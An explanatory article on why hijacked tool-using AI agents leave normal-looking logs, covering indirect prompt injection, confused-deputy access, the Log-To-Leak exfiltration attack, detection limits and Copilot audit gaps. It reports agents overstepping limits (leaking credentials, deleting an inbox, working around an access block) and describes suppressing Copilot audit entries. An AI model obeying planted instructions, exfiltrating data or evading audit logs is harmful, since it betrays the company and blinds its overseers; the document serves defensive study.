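# Why security failures in tool-using language models look normal in logs, and how the possible damage grows with tools and data sources

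## How a company assistant reads, acts and leaves records

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail search, a file store, a customer database or a program that sends messages. Companies use agents to answer support requests, write code and look things up across several systems at once. This creates a security weakness, because agents read a lot of text written by strangers and sometimes follow instructions in it as though they came from the company. Since the agent has permission to take the resulting actions, the company's records show an authorised account doing authorised work. The possible harm depends on what the agent can access.

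### One run, step by step

A model produces text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and cannot send mail or open a file by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". Instead, the model can produce a tool call, a structured request that other software then carries out. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call has an identifier, the name of a tool and an input object with the arguments. The software uses the identifier to match the result to the request.

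The assistant's software runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user without a tool call, which may take hundreds of calls. The model's context is all the text it reads before its next step: the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and every earlier call and result.

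Take as a standing example an invented support assistant at a software company. It has four tools, with which it can read a support ticket, search the company's mail, search the company's files and send mail. A harmless run looks like this:

1. An employee types "Please answer ticket 4182." The software places the request in the context, after the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the four tools.
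2. The model produces a call to read the ticket. The software runs it and appends the ticket's text: a customer paid twice for March and wants to know whether a refund is coming.
3. The model produces a call to search the mail for the customer's address and "March invoice". The result is a note from the finance department confirming the double charge, with a refund date of 3 April.
4. The model produces a call to search the files for the refund policy. The result is a passage giving five working days for a bank transfer.
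5. The model produces a call to send the customer a mail with the date and the waiting time. The mail server returns a confirmation.
6. The model produces a closing message to the employee, with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Only step 5 was an outward action, meaning a call that changes something or carries data out. The other three calls read material the company already held. But by the time the model composed that mail, its context held the words of at least five authors: the developer, the employee, the customer, someone in finance and whoever wrote the refund policy. None of it had dropped out along the way. In Codex, as Bolin notes, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, so in an agent built that way the customer's words from step 2 are still there at step 5. (Very long runs are an exception: past a certain length Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter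 stand-in.)

### Retrieval, connectors and credentials

Step 4 is an example of retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document store and places the matching passages in the context. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk on what NVIDIA's security team had found in deployed systems, distinguishes plain retrieval from tool use. In plain retrieval, fixed code looks up passages that match the question, then has the model generate an answer from them. In a tool-using agent, the model picks the tools and their parameters and reprocesses the results until it finishes. A retrieved passage can distort the answer in either design, but in an agent it can also influence which call comes next.

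The four tools can come from different makers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. MCP is a common standard that lets outside servers offer tools and data to an agent. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) documentation, the application the employee works in is the host, and it creates a separate client for each server. The support assistant could use one server for mail and another for files without the company writing custom code for either.

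The release post for the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits. Downloads don't show how many agents are in use, but the standard is plainly in wide use. In the new version, every request is self-contained. It includes the name of the client application, and it puts the name of the tool in a header, where a company's gateway can check it. The post's sample request calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters", on behalf of a client named "my-app". Those fields identify the application and the action, but the text that led the model to request the action stays with the host.

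Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients keep their connections to different servers separate, but in an ordinary agent loop the results from every server end up together in the model's context. Tool descriptions go into the context too, and under the MCP specification implementers should treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A call succeeds only if the receiving system accepts its credentials, which are a password, key or token showing which account is acting. The software that runs the call can attach them without the model reading them. The company must choose whether the assistant acts with the access of the employee who made the request or through a shared service account. Manning's *Securing GenAI*, a book chapter on protecting such systems, recommends the employee's own permissions, because an assistant with a powerful shared account can fetch records for people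 who have no right to them. Security engineers call a program that can be misused this way a confused deputy.

Suppose the support assistant uses a single shared account that can search every employee's mail and all company files and can write to any address. This account is convenient to set up, but it gives the assistant far more access than least privilege allows, the rule that a program should have only the access its current task needs. To handle ticket 4182, the assistant needed access only to that ticket, one mail thread and one policy document, and permission to write to one customer.

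### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is an attack in which someone supplies text that makes a model depart from its developer's or user's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant. In the indirect form, the attacker plants instructions in content the assistant will read later, such as a web page, document or email, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user.

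Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first set out the indirect form of prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues showed working attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on mock applications they had built on GPT-4. The chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and they found that instructions on that page took effect even when the user could not see them. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running untrusted code. They also suggested that attackers might send an email containing instructions, which an assistant would read and follow by looking up personal data and sending emails.

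The customer behind ticket 4182 has no account on the company's systems and never types into the support assistant, yet a paragraph of the customer's writing enters its context at step 2. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) includes a ticket of this kind in its test material. It gives a contact address, a telephone number and a date, followed by a note demanding that whatever AI processes the ticket reveal its hidden instructions. Harang defines an attacker as anyone who can get content into the prompt, a definition that covers this customer. A channel is any route by which text that an attacker can influence reaches the context, such as tickets, incoming mail and shared files.

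### Why the context has no dependable boundary

Older systems also mixed commands with data, and engineers solved the problem by separating the two. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a 1980s standard called Signaling System 7 that moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers learned to send the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine cannot treat the text as a command, whatever it contains.

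Language models have no counterpart to this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that a model only predicts the next token and makes no underlying distinction between data and instructions. The model needs to read the ticket to answer it, and it reads the ticket by the same process it applies to the employee's request. An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that the model uses the same embedding whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data, so the word "send" starts out identical in the ticket and in the employee's request.

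Developers try to supply the missing boundary with labels. Special markers in the context show which text comes from the system's developer, which from the user and which from a tool, and training teaches the model to give them different weight. The model is supposed to treat text from a tool as information and never as instructions. But this is only a learned habit. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weakly the labels hold. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to read the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave it a conversation that included the model's own reasoning, and its results depended almost entirely on how the text sounded. The classifier put the probability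 that the reasoning passages were the model's reasoning at 85 percent with correct labels, 83 percent with no labels and 85 percent with everything labelled as the user's text.

The same measurement was also related to whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent when the planted text registered least strongly as user text to 70 percent when it registered most strongly.

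A model does not obey every command it comes across. In an agent test by Ye and colleagues, plain planted commands worked 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model but one, and 26 percent on that one. A more elaborate injection raised the figure to between 56 and 70 percent. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may resist better, but these results suggest that the boundary is undependable rather than absent, since it mostly held against the expected attack but often failed against a more elaborate one. Even when a model recognises an attack, it may not defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite a test by Dong and colleagues on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, covering 634 turns in which the model had met an injection and a probe of its internal state had flagged it. In 47 percent of those turns, the model described the risk but took no defensive action.

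People disagree about whether a real boundary between instructions and data is possible. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no dedicated mechanism for separating them in any of the nine models it covered, and neither careful prompting nor further training separated them reliably without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* proposes changing the architecture to rotate the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions. It reports better separation scores, but these don't guarantee separation. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. As of April 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) still described applications that mix developer instructions and third-party data in one context with no reliable way to keep them apart.

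### What a run leaves behind, and what it could have reached

The harmless run leaves two kinds of record. One is an audit log, which records who did what to which object and when. For step 5, the mail server's audit log might hold a single line with the assistant's account, the action "send", the customer's address and the time, 10:42. If planted text in the ticket had caused the email, the line would have the same fields.

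A trace is a step-by-step record of one agent run, with the request, the context, the tool calls and their results. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, builds traces from units called spans. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses one span for each call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. The run on ticket 4182 would produce five such spans because the software queried the model five times. If the spans included the contents of each call, a reader could see that the refund date in the mail came from the finance department's note. Investigating an attack is harder. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, describes the task as determining whether malicious content influenced a later tool call, the value of an argument, a memory update or an external action. The mail server's log line doesn't contain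 enough information to determine this.

Full traces are sensitive. Harang gave the example of an assistant built on private notes from job interviews. The cloud-hosted model's logs stored prompts and responses, which included large excerpts of the notes. He advised companies to avoid logging prompts wherever possible. Sixteen months later, David C advised them to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. A company that doesn't log prompts has little from which to reconstruct an attack, but logging them in full creates another store of confidential text.

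An assistant's attack surface is the set of channels an attacker can use. For the support assistant, it includes the text of every ticket. The blast radius is everything a compromised agent could read, change or send with its access. Here it includes every employee's mailbox, whatever the ticket is about. A public web form that creates tickets increases only the attack surface, while permission to delete files increases only the blast radius. The mail search increases both, because it brings outsiders' messages into the context and gives the assistant access to the company's correspondence.

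Attack success rate, one of the two rates used in most measurements of attacks and defences, is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Studies define that goal differently. Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Gupta and Tembey required visible, material compliance in the model's response, so quoting the planted instruction or refusing it did not count. By that standard, 800 of their 2,000 attacks (40 percent) succeeded on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 569 (28 percent) on Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, both open models. They had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, so neither figure estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

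A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms when there are many events. If a company's agents make 10,000 harmless tool calls a day, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent raises 100 false alarms a day.

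## Why a hijacked action looks like a legitimate one

### A compiler that overwrote the bills

The idea of the confused deputy is older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a compiler, a program that translates source code for a machine to run, at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

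Nobody stole a password or bypassed a check. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority. Users gave it their access when they ran it, and its licence gave it Tymshare's access. Its request to the operating system did not show which authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have told the compiler to write to it.

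The support assistant is in the same position as the compiler. An employee's request sets its task and the company's shared account gives it access, but the customer's ticket can change how it uses that access. The assistant's calls, like the compiler's request, do not show whose instructions it is following.

In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model is harder to secure than an ordinary program. A program's code determines its requests, so an attacker has to change the code or steal the program's credential. A model's requests depend on everything in its context and can vary between identical runs. A thousand passed tests show that misuse is rare but cannot rule it out.

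One experiment used a system that holds data for several client organisations, called tenants. In one version, the model specified which tenant's data to retrieve, and the server correctly checked whether the account had a right to that data. In 41 trials with a plausible pretext, the model made 26 requests outside its proper scope. The server granted all 26 because it checked only what the account could access.

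### Two runs, one set of log lines

Ticket 4182 could come in two versions. In the harmless version, the customer asks only about the refund. In the hijacked version, the customer adds a paragraph asking whatever software reads the ticket for another client's contract prices. The assistant complies. It searches the files for the other client's contract instead of the refund policy, and it includes the prices in the email along with the refund date.

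Suppose the company's audit log has five fields: the employee who started the run, the account whose credential the software used, the tool, the object and the time. These are the lines from each version:

| Harmless run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|
| m.weber, support-assistant, read ticket, ticket 4182, 10:41:07 | m.weber, support-assistant, read ticket, ticket 4182, 10:41:07 |
| m.weber, support-assistant, search mail, all mailboxes, 10:41:16 | m.weber, support-assistant, search mail, all mailboxes, 10:41:15 |
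| m.weber, support-assistant, search files, company files, 10:41:24 | m.weber, support-assistant, search files, company files, 10:41:26 |
| m.weber, support-assistant, send mail, customer's address, 10:42:03 | m.weber, support-assistant, send mail, customer's address, 10:42:09 |

The user field is correct in both columns because Weber typed the request both times. The customer wrote the words that changed the run, but the log has no field for a text's author.

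The credential is also genuine. In the hijacked run, the company's own software attached it on the usual server, so security teams would not see a login from an unfamiliar machine or country, as they might with a stolen password.

The tools are the same because the attacker only needed to find a document and send an email, which answering a refund question also requires.

The object field comes closest to distinguishing the runs, but both file searches cover the whole store, so both lines contain "company files". If the log also recorded the search terms or the documents returned, it would show a contract where an analyst would expect a refund policy. The recipient matches because the attacker is a real customer waiting for a reply. If the attacker's planted paragraph had included instructions to send the prices to another address, the last line would have contained an address unconnected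 to the ticket.

The times differ by a few seconds, as they would between any two runs. The hijacked run starts when an employee picks up the ticket, not at an hour the attacker chooses, so it falls within working hours.

### Permitted, familiar and requested

An analyst who describes these log lines as normal could mean that a tool call was permitted (the account's access covers it), familiar (it resembles the account's past calls), or requested (the user's task needs it).

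Access controls allow the search for the other client's contract because the shared account can search every company file. Anomaly detectors check whether a call is unusual, and this one isn't, because the assistant searches the files for many tickets. But the request, "Please answer ticket 4182," doesn't call for another client's prices. Checking whether a call fits the request requires the request itself, which the audit log does not contain.

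Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, checks tool calls against the user's request. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the request into a plan of the tools and values the task needs, and ordinary code then compares every call with that plan. In one example from AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to send an email, and in the recorded run the agent sent it. The agent had permission to send email, but the request did not require it, so the check would have blocked the call.

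The support assistant's case is harder because answering a ticket does call for an email to the customer. A plan that listed only tools would therefore let the hijacked email through. The problem is the email's content, which requests often don't specify. In Shavit's plans, 61 percent of the steps put no limit on a call's arguments. In about 15 percent of harmless runs, the plans also missed at least one tool that the agent used. Software can check whether a call is permitted, but deciding whether a user's request justifies it often takes judgement.

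Checking for unusual behaviour is a weak way to detect hijacking, because an attacker who uses an agent's everyday tools produces behaviour that looks normal. In Shavit's simulated sessions, detectors of unusual behaviour caught only 7 to 12 percent of hijacked calls at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, describes an extreme case in which an agent and an ordinary program run the same script in the same way, with the same pattern of network connections, and differ only in the remote service they contact. A detector that ignores which service they contact has to flag both or neither.

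### A ceiling on what any detector can catch

When the records overlap without being identical, the same problem can be stated exactly. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of log records from harmless runs and $P_1$ the distribution from hijacked runs. A detector that reads only the log raises an alarm on some set $A$ of records. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the probability that it flags a harmless run, is $P_0(A)$. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the probability that it flags a hijacked run, is $P_1(A)$.

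The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability that any set of records can show:

$$TV(P_1, P_0) = \max_A |P_1(A) - P_0(A)|$$

The distance is 0 if the two kinds of run produce records with identical probabilities, and 1 if no record could come from both. The detector's own set is one of the sets in that maximum, so its difference cannot be larger:

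$$TPR - FPR \le TV(P_1, P_0)$$

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) uses this standard result to explain why automatic checks miss failures in programs written by agents. When only the log is available, the result applies equally to a simple rule, a trained model or a human analyst.

Suppose the distance is 0.10 and the company accepts a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Any detection algorithm that uses these records can then have a true-positive rate of at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so it will miss at least 85 percent of hijacked runs. With 10,000 harmless runs and 20 hijacked ones a day, the company would investigate about 500 false alarms and catch, on average, no more than three attacks.

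The formula has to include the false-positive rate because any detector can catch every attack by flagging everything. Cao and colleagues asked a coding agent for a monitor with broad coverage of its game-playing program. The monitor caught all of the program's failures, but it also raised an alarm in 99.75 percent of the episodes in which nothing had changed.

Suppose a log records only whether an email's recipient has written to the company before, which is true for 90 percent of harmless emails and 80 percent of hijacked ones. The distance is then 0.10, the difference between the two percentages. If the company flags every email to a recipient who has not written before, it catches 20 percent of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 10 percent. It could lower that rate to 5 percent by flagging a random half of these emails, but it would then catch only 10 percent of the attacks. The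 15 percent from the formula is an upper limit, and the detection rate achievable with a real log may be lower.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which studies groups of agents that secretly coordinate to explore a system, expresses the limit on detection as accuracy. If half of all cases are attacks, the best possible share of correct verdicts is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + TV)$, where TV is the total variation distance between the log distributions of attacks and harmless work. For a distance of 0.10, that is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If an attacker reproduces the harmless distribution exactly, the distance is 0 and no detector does better than guessing. The distance therefore depends on the attack as well as the log, so a log that separates clumsy attacks from ordinary work may be of little use for detecting careful ones.

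Recording another field in the log can improve the best possible detection and never worsens it, because a detector can always ignore the extra field. The improvement may be large. Suppose the log now records whether a mail contains text from another client's file, which is true of 1 percent of harmless mails and 60 percent of hijacked ones. An alarm on that field alone catches 60 percent of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so the distance between the distributions of harmless and hijacked logs is at least 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59.

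How many failures a check catches depends on which fields it reads. In the arcade game Seaquest, the checks that agents had written for their own programs missed 52 percent of failures. When Cao and colleagues extended the checks to related measurements, the miss rate fell to 3.7 percent, but unrelated measurements lowered it only to 50 percent. These failures came from changes to the game rather than from an attacker, but the same limit applies to attacks.

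Raising the limit on how well a detector can perform also doesn't guarantee a better detector. Shavit gave one behavioural detector an additional score for how well each call fitted the current request. The score carried no useful information about who was typing, and when a different person took over a session, the detector caught 4.7 percentage points fewer of that person's actions than without the score, at the same false-positive rate.

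### Finishing the task while leaking it

A hijacked agent can still complete the user's task, so users may not notice the attack from the quality of its work. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack of this kind. The attacker operates an MCP server that a company has connected to its agent, and plants instructions in the description of one of the server's tools. The agent does the task with the legitimate tools, but before replying, it makes one more call, which sends the attacker the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's answer.

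Hu and colleagues ran 555 queries across five servers (GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, a market-data service and a browser-automation service), using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B as agents. GPT-5 could not produce valid calls for two of the servers, which left 18 working pairs of model and server. Attack success in those pairs ranged from 62.64 to 100 percent, and it was at least 80 percent in 15 of them. When the extra call succeeded, between 76.55 and 95.64 percent of the stolen information in its four fields matched the originals, depending on the pair.

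In 16 of the 18 pairs, the share of tasks completed changed by at most 6.63 percentage points, and the largest of those changes was an improvement. In the other two, GPT-5's completion rate fell by 21.50 points on GitHub and 18.38 on Mapbox. For most pairs, a company that monitored only whether its agents finished their tasks would have had almost no evidence of a hijack.

Hu and colleagues point out that a user might notice the extra call even when the task is completed. They reproduced the attack in two commercial applications, Cursor and Claude Desktop, and the extra call appears in the screenshots. An audit log that preserves the order of calls could also show it. But the company had approved the server and the tool looked like routine logging, so an analyst would still have to know that the call did not belong there.

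The attack also works only if the company has connected the attacker's server and the software allows the call without separate approval. Results vary by model. GPT-5 made the extra call every time on GitHub, Mapbox and PayPal, more often than the older GPT-4o. But in a small pilot by Shavit, GPT-5.2 did not follow a different planted instruction in any of 20 runs.

### The same records without an attacker

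Accidents can leave equally ordinary records. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, published in November 2026, relays a case from NordLayer, a security vendor that found it with its own monitoring product and has an interest in alarming customers. A quality assurance engineer had asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

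The project's instructions had pointed to that file, and the assistant had access to it. The task needed only one token from the file, but a log entry for opening it would not show that. Repetition makes the leak harder to catch, because a detector trained on those three weeks of activity would have treated it as normal. The clearest sign was in the session's text. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant collected all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials.

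Two other vendor reports describe routine work that ended in a leak. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers findings by the security firm Glow. Coding agents needed to show reviewers images that GitHub would not display from a private repository, so they put the images in public repositories. In 93 percent of cases, the public repository was under the developer's own username rather than the company's account.

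Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, another security firm, found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a settings file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had stored commands there after developers approved them. Scanners that look for the typical format of a key mostly missed passwords typed into commands, because these passwords look like any other word.

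Misuse by insiders is even harder to detect because the insider writes the request. In another NordLayer case that TechRadar describes, a company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from reading internal documentation pages. The employee asked whether a newly created access token would provide another way in, and it did. The employee may only have wanted convenience, but someone who meant to steal the pages could have typed the same question and left the same records. Checking the access against the user's request doesn't help either, because the user asked for it. Shavit found the same problem when another person took over a session, since the tool calls matched the new tasks that person requested.

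### Failures that do stand out

Some hijacked agents behave in ways that monitoring tools can detect. *How Do You Know When an AI Agent Has Gone Rogue?* (Ewing, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that a hijacked agent appears to every security monitoring tool to be doing its job. Some hijacked agents try things their account cannot do, and the receiving system refuses. Others cause errors by calling tools with invalid arguments, or contact an address the company has never dealt with. Unusual volume can also reveal an attack. If the support assistant normally sends 40 emails a day, 4,000 would be hard to miss.

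Some failures are obvious from their effects. Ewing recounts that in 2026 an agent at Meta deleted an employee's entire inbox, and one at Amazon rebuilt a deployment environment and took a cloud service offline for 13 hours. Even a crude alarm can catch failures that lower performance. Cao and colleagues tested a rule that raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their usual number. In the three settings where they compared it most fully, two arcade games and a simulated cloud service, it missed only 7 to 9 percent of failures. The rule would have been of little use against the Log-To-Leak attack, because most agents still completed their tasks.

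Refusals and errors are not proof of an attack, because harmless agents cause them too. The employee in the documentation case ran into a refusal before finding another way in. But refusals give an analyst something to examine, and their number depends partly on how the company sets its permissions. Baig and colleagues describe a database in which the agent's account has no direct access to the underlying tables, so a query that tries to bypass the approved views fails with an error. If a system instead relies on each tool to filter out other tenants' data, a tool that is missing the filter returns that data without an error.

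The support assistant's shared account had permission to run the hijacked search at 10:41:26, and the log line for it looked like any other. If the account had been limited to documents linked to the customer on the ticket, the search for another client's contract would have failed. A log that recorded refusals would then have included an entry for the failed search, which the log of the harmless run would not have had.

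## What company logs record and what they leave out

The five-field log for ticket 4182 was simplified. A real run leaves records in several systems with different owners, and each owner decides which fields to keep. An investigator may find a full record of the agent's sign-in but none of the text that redirected the agent.

### Five records of one run

An agent run can leave records in an identity log, an application log, the model provider's log, an audit log at each tool or service, and a network log. Details vary by product, but the usual contents are these:

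| Record | Typical fields | Who controls it | What an investigator cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity log | Account, application, device, sign-in method, time | The company, through its identity service | What the agent did after signing in |
| Application log | Model, tool names, token counts, errors, duration | Whoever runs the agent's software | Under common defaults, what text the model read or wrote |
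| Model provider's log | Customer account, model, usage, time, sometimes the full request | The provider | Which employee made the request, unless the application passes that on |
| Tool or service audit log | Account, action, object, time, outcome | The service's owner, who usually lets the company search it | Why the account acted |
| Network log | Source, destination, volume, time | The company, for its own network | The contents of encrypted traffic, and any connection between outside servers |

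In the hijacked version of ticket 4182, the identity log might show only that the shared account signed in that morning, because software can reuse one sign-in for many runs. The application log shows five queries to the model and four tool calls. The model provider received the customer's planted paragraph in four of the queries, so it held the best evidence of the attack, at least briefly. Its policies and its contract with the company determine how long it keeps such text. The mail server logged one email, and the network log shows encrypted connections to familiar addresses.

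Sign-in records are better at exposing weak access rules. In *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Soto examined sign-ins to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, in a test environment. In one sign-in, the user had passed multi-factor authentication but was using a device the organisation did not manage, and no access policy had applied. An administrator could act on that, but the support assistant's sign-in looks normal in both versions of ticket 4182.

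### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Companies have the most freedom over the application log, at least for agents they run themselves. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the software normally records the type of operation, the model, the number of input and output tokens, and why the model stopped generating. For a tool call, it records the tool's name and the call's identifier.

OpenTelemetry uses the label "opt-in" for the developer's instructions, the chat history, the model's output, the search query, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and result of each tool call. Its conventions recommend that logging software not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user turns this on. A company that keeps the defaults therefore has no prompts, retrieved text or tool results in its traces.

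For ticket 4182, the default traces of both runs would show the same four tools in the same order. The token counts might differ, because the planted paragraph adds tokens and a contract may be longer than a refund policy. But tickets and documents vary in length anyway, so a difference in token counts is weak evidence of an attack.

Opting in can still leave gaps. The field for retrieved documents only has to contain an identifier and a relevance score for each one, so an analyst would have to find the document, which someone may have edited since. The retrieved passage should appear in the chat history if the company records that, but the conventions allow software to filter or shorten messages. Some tools may also leave no span, because application code often runs tools directly and automatic logging may not cover them. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add logging by hand in those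 cases.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the text. The default is to leave it out. A company can also put it directly in the trace, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing, where volumes are manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the storage complies with them. For production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the trace. The company can then let engineers see how long a call took without giving them access to the customer's mail.

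Separate storage also helps with sampling, the practice of keeping only some traces to save money. If the logging software supports a custom function for uploading text, the conventions recommend running it even for traces that aren't kept. Otherwise a company that kept one trace in a hundred would probably discard the text of a rare attack.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* now lists each current field as moved to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, a vendor, says that repository is still in development and that content capture is still opt-in. The field for the model's provider was also renamed from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the new name alone can miss older records.

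### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record

Companies that buy an assistant have less control over what is logged, because the vendor designs the record. Microsoft automatically creates an audit record when someone uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, if the organisation has auditing turned on. The record identifies the user, the time, the application they were working in and any agent or plugin involved. A field called AccessedResources lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed for the request, with each item's name, location, sensitivity label and type of access, such as read or modify.

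The record also lists messages, but only as identifiers, without their text. In a sample record in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, the prompt appears as the number 1715186983849, flagged as a prompt, and the response as another number. The same record shows that Copilot read a file called Document1.docx and had web search available. An analyst could tell from this record that a user's Copilot session opened the file, but not what the user asked or which passage Copilot used.

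On a page about managing Copilot data, Microsoft writes that the audit log captures prompts and responses, but elsewhere it warns analysts that the table fed by this log does not contain their text. Both statements can be true only if "captures" means that the log records the event. The text is available through other tools. A separate Microsoft data-security tool attempts to retrieve the chat text belonging to an event, and an administrator with the right privileges can export prompts and responses through a tool for legal investigations.

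Two flags in the current schema relate directly to attacks. One marks a prompt that attempted a jailbreak, which means trying to get around the model's safety rules. The other marks a resource in which Microsoft's software detected a "cross prompt injection attack", its name for indirect prompt injection. If the software detected the planted paragraph in a ticket, an analyst could use this flag to find the document responsible, which the invented log for ticket 4182 did not allow. If the software misses an attack, the record looks the same as one for a clean document. Neither flag appears in the schema in the *Copilot interaction events overview*, whose samples date from December 2023, so analysts with older records should check that the fields exist before treating a missing flag as a sign that no attack was detected.

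The audit log may also be turned off, or may not go back far enough. According to Microsoft, auditing is on by default for enterprise customers but not for small and medium business licences or unmanaged free trials, and the log keeps records for 180 days by default. For AI applications from other companies, the customer has to turn on a paid service that charges by the number of records.

It is unclear how much activity one log line should cover when an agent runs for longer. Microsoft's list of typical audit events for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can run scheduled prompts and work in a browser, includes a user starting a browser task and a user running a scheduled prompt. An analyst can use the line for the start of a browser task to see when to look, but the text that could hijack the agent is on the pages it visits afterwards.

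### Why companies leave the text out

Prompts are left out of the log deliberately and for good reasons. Soto compares the Copilot audit log with Microsoft's email log, which omits the subject line and body. Employees put confidential and personal matters into prompts, and many administrators can read a general audit log. If the log included prompts, an attacker who took over one administrator's account could search everyone's prompts for company secrets.

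Size and cost are also reasons to leave content out of logs. If a run queries the model five times, the log can store the same ticket four times. OpenTelemetry warns that the content may exceed the size limits of monitoring systems. Soto notes that monitoring prompts and responses in Microsoft 365 requires extra paid capacity and can be expensive.

Records can also create legal work. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if a record shows Copilot opened certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant. Copilot may have opened them only briefly while searching for an answer, and the employee may never have seen them.

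These are better reasons to restrict who can read the text than to discard it. Keeping the text in a separate store with its own access rules deals with most of the privacy problem, though the store costs money and attackers can still target it.

### The Copilot records that were missing

A log can also omit events that it is documented to record. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relied on Copilot's audit records when he noticed that some were incomplete. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents while the log showed no access to the file.

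Korman then found a way to make it happen on request. When he asked Copilot to summarize a file, the log showed the access, but if he also told it not to link to the file, the log entry for the file was missing. This worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot. An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used it to read documents without leaving the usual log entries.

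The pattern suggests that the log entry depended on the link in Copilot's answer, not on the opening of the file. If so, the logging was done in the wrong place. Software that opens a file can log the access whatever the model writes afterwards, but anything in the model's context can influence a log built from its answer. A planted instruction to omit the link might also have worked, but Korman described only requests typed by a user.

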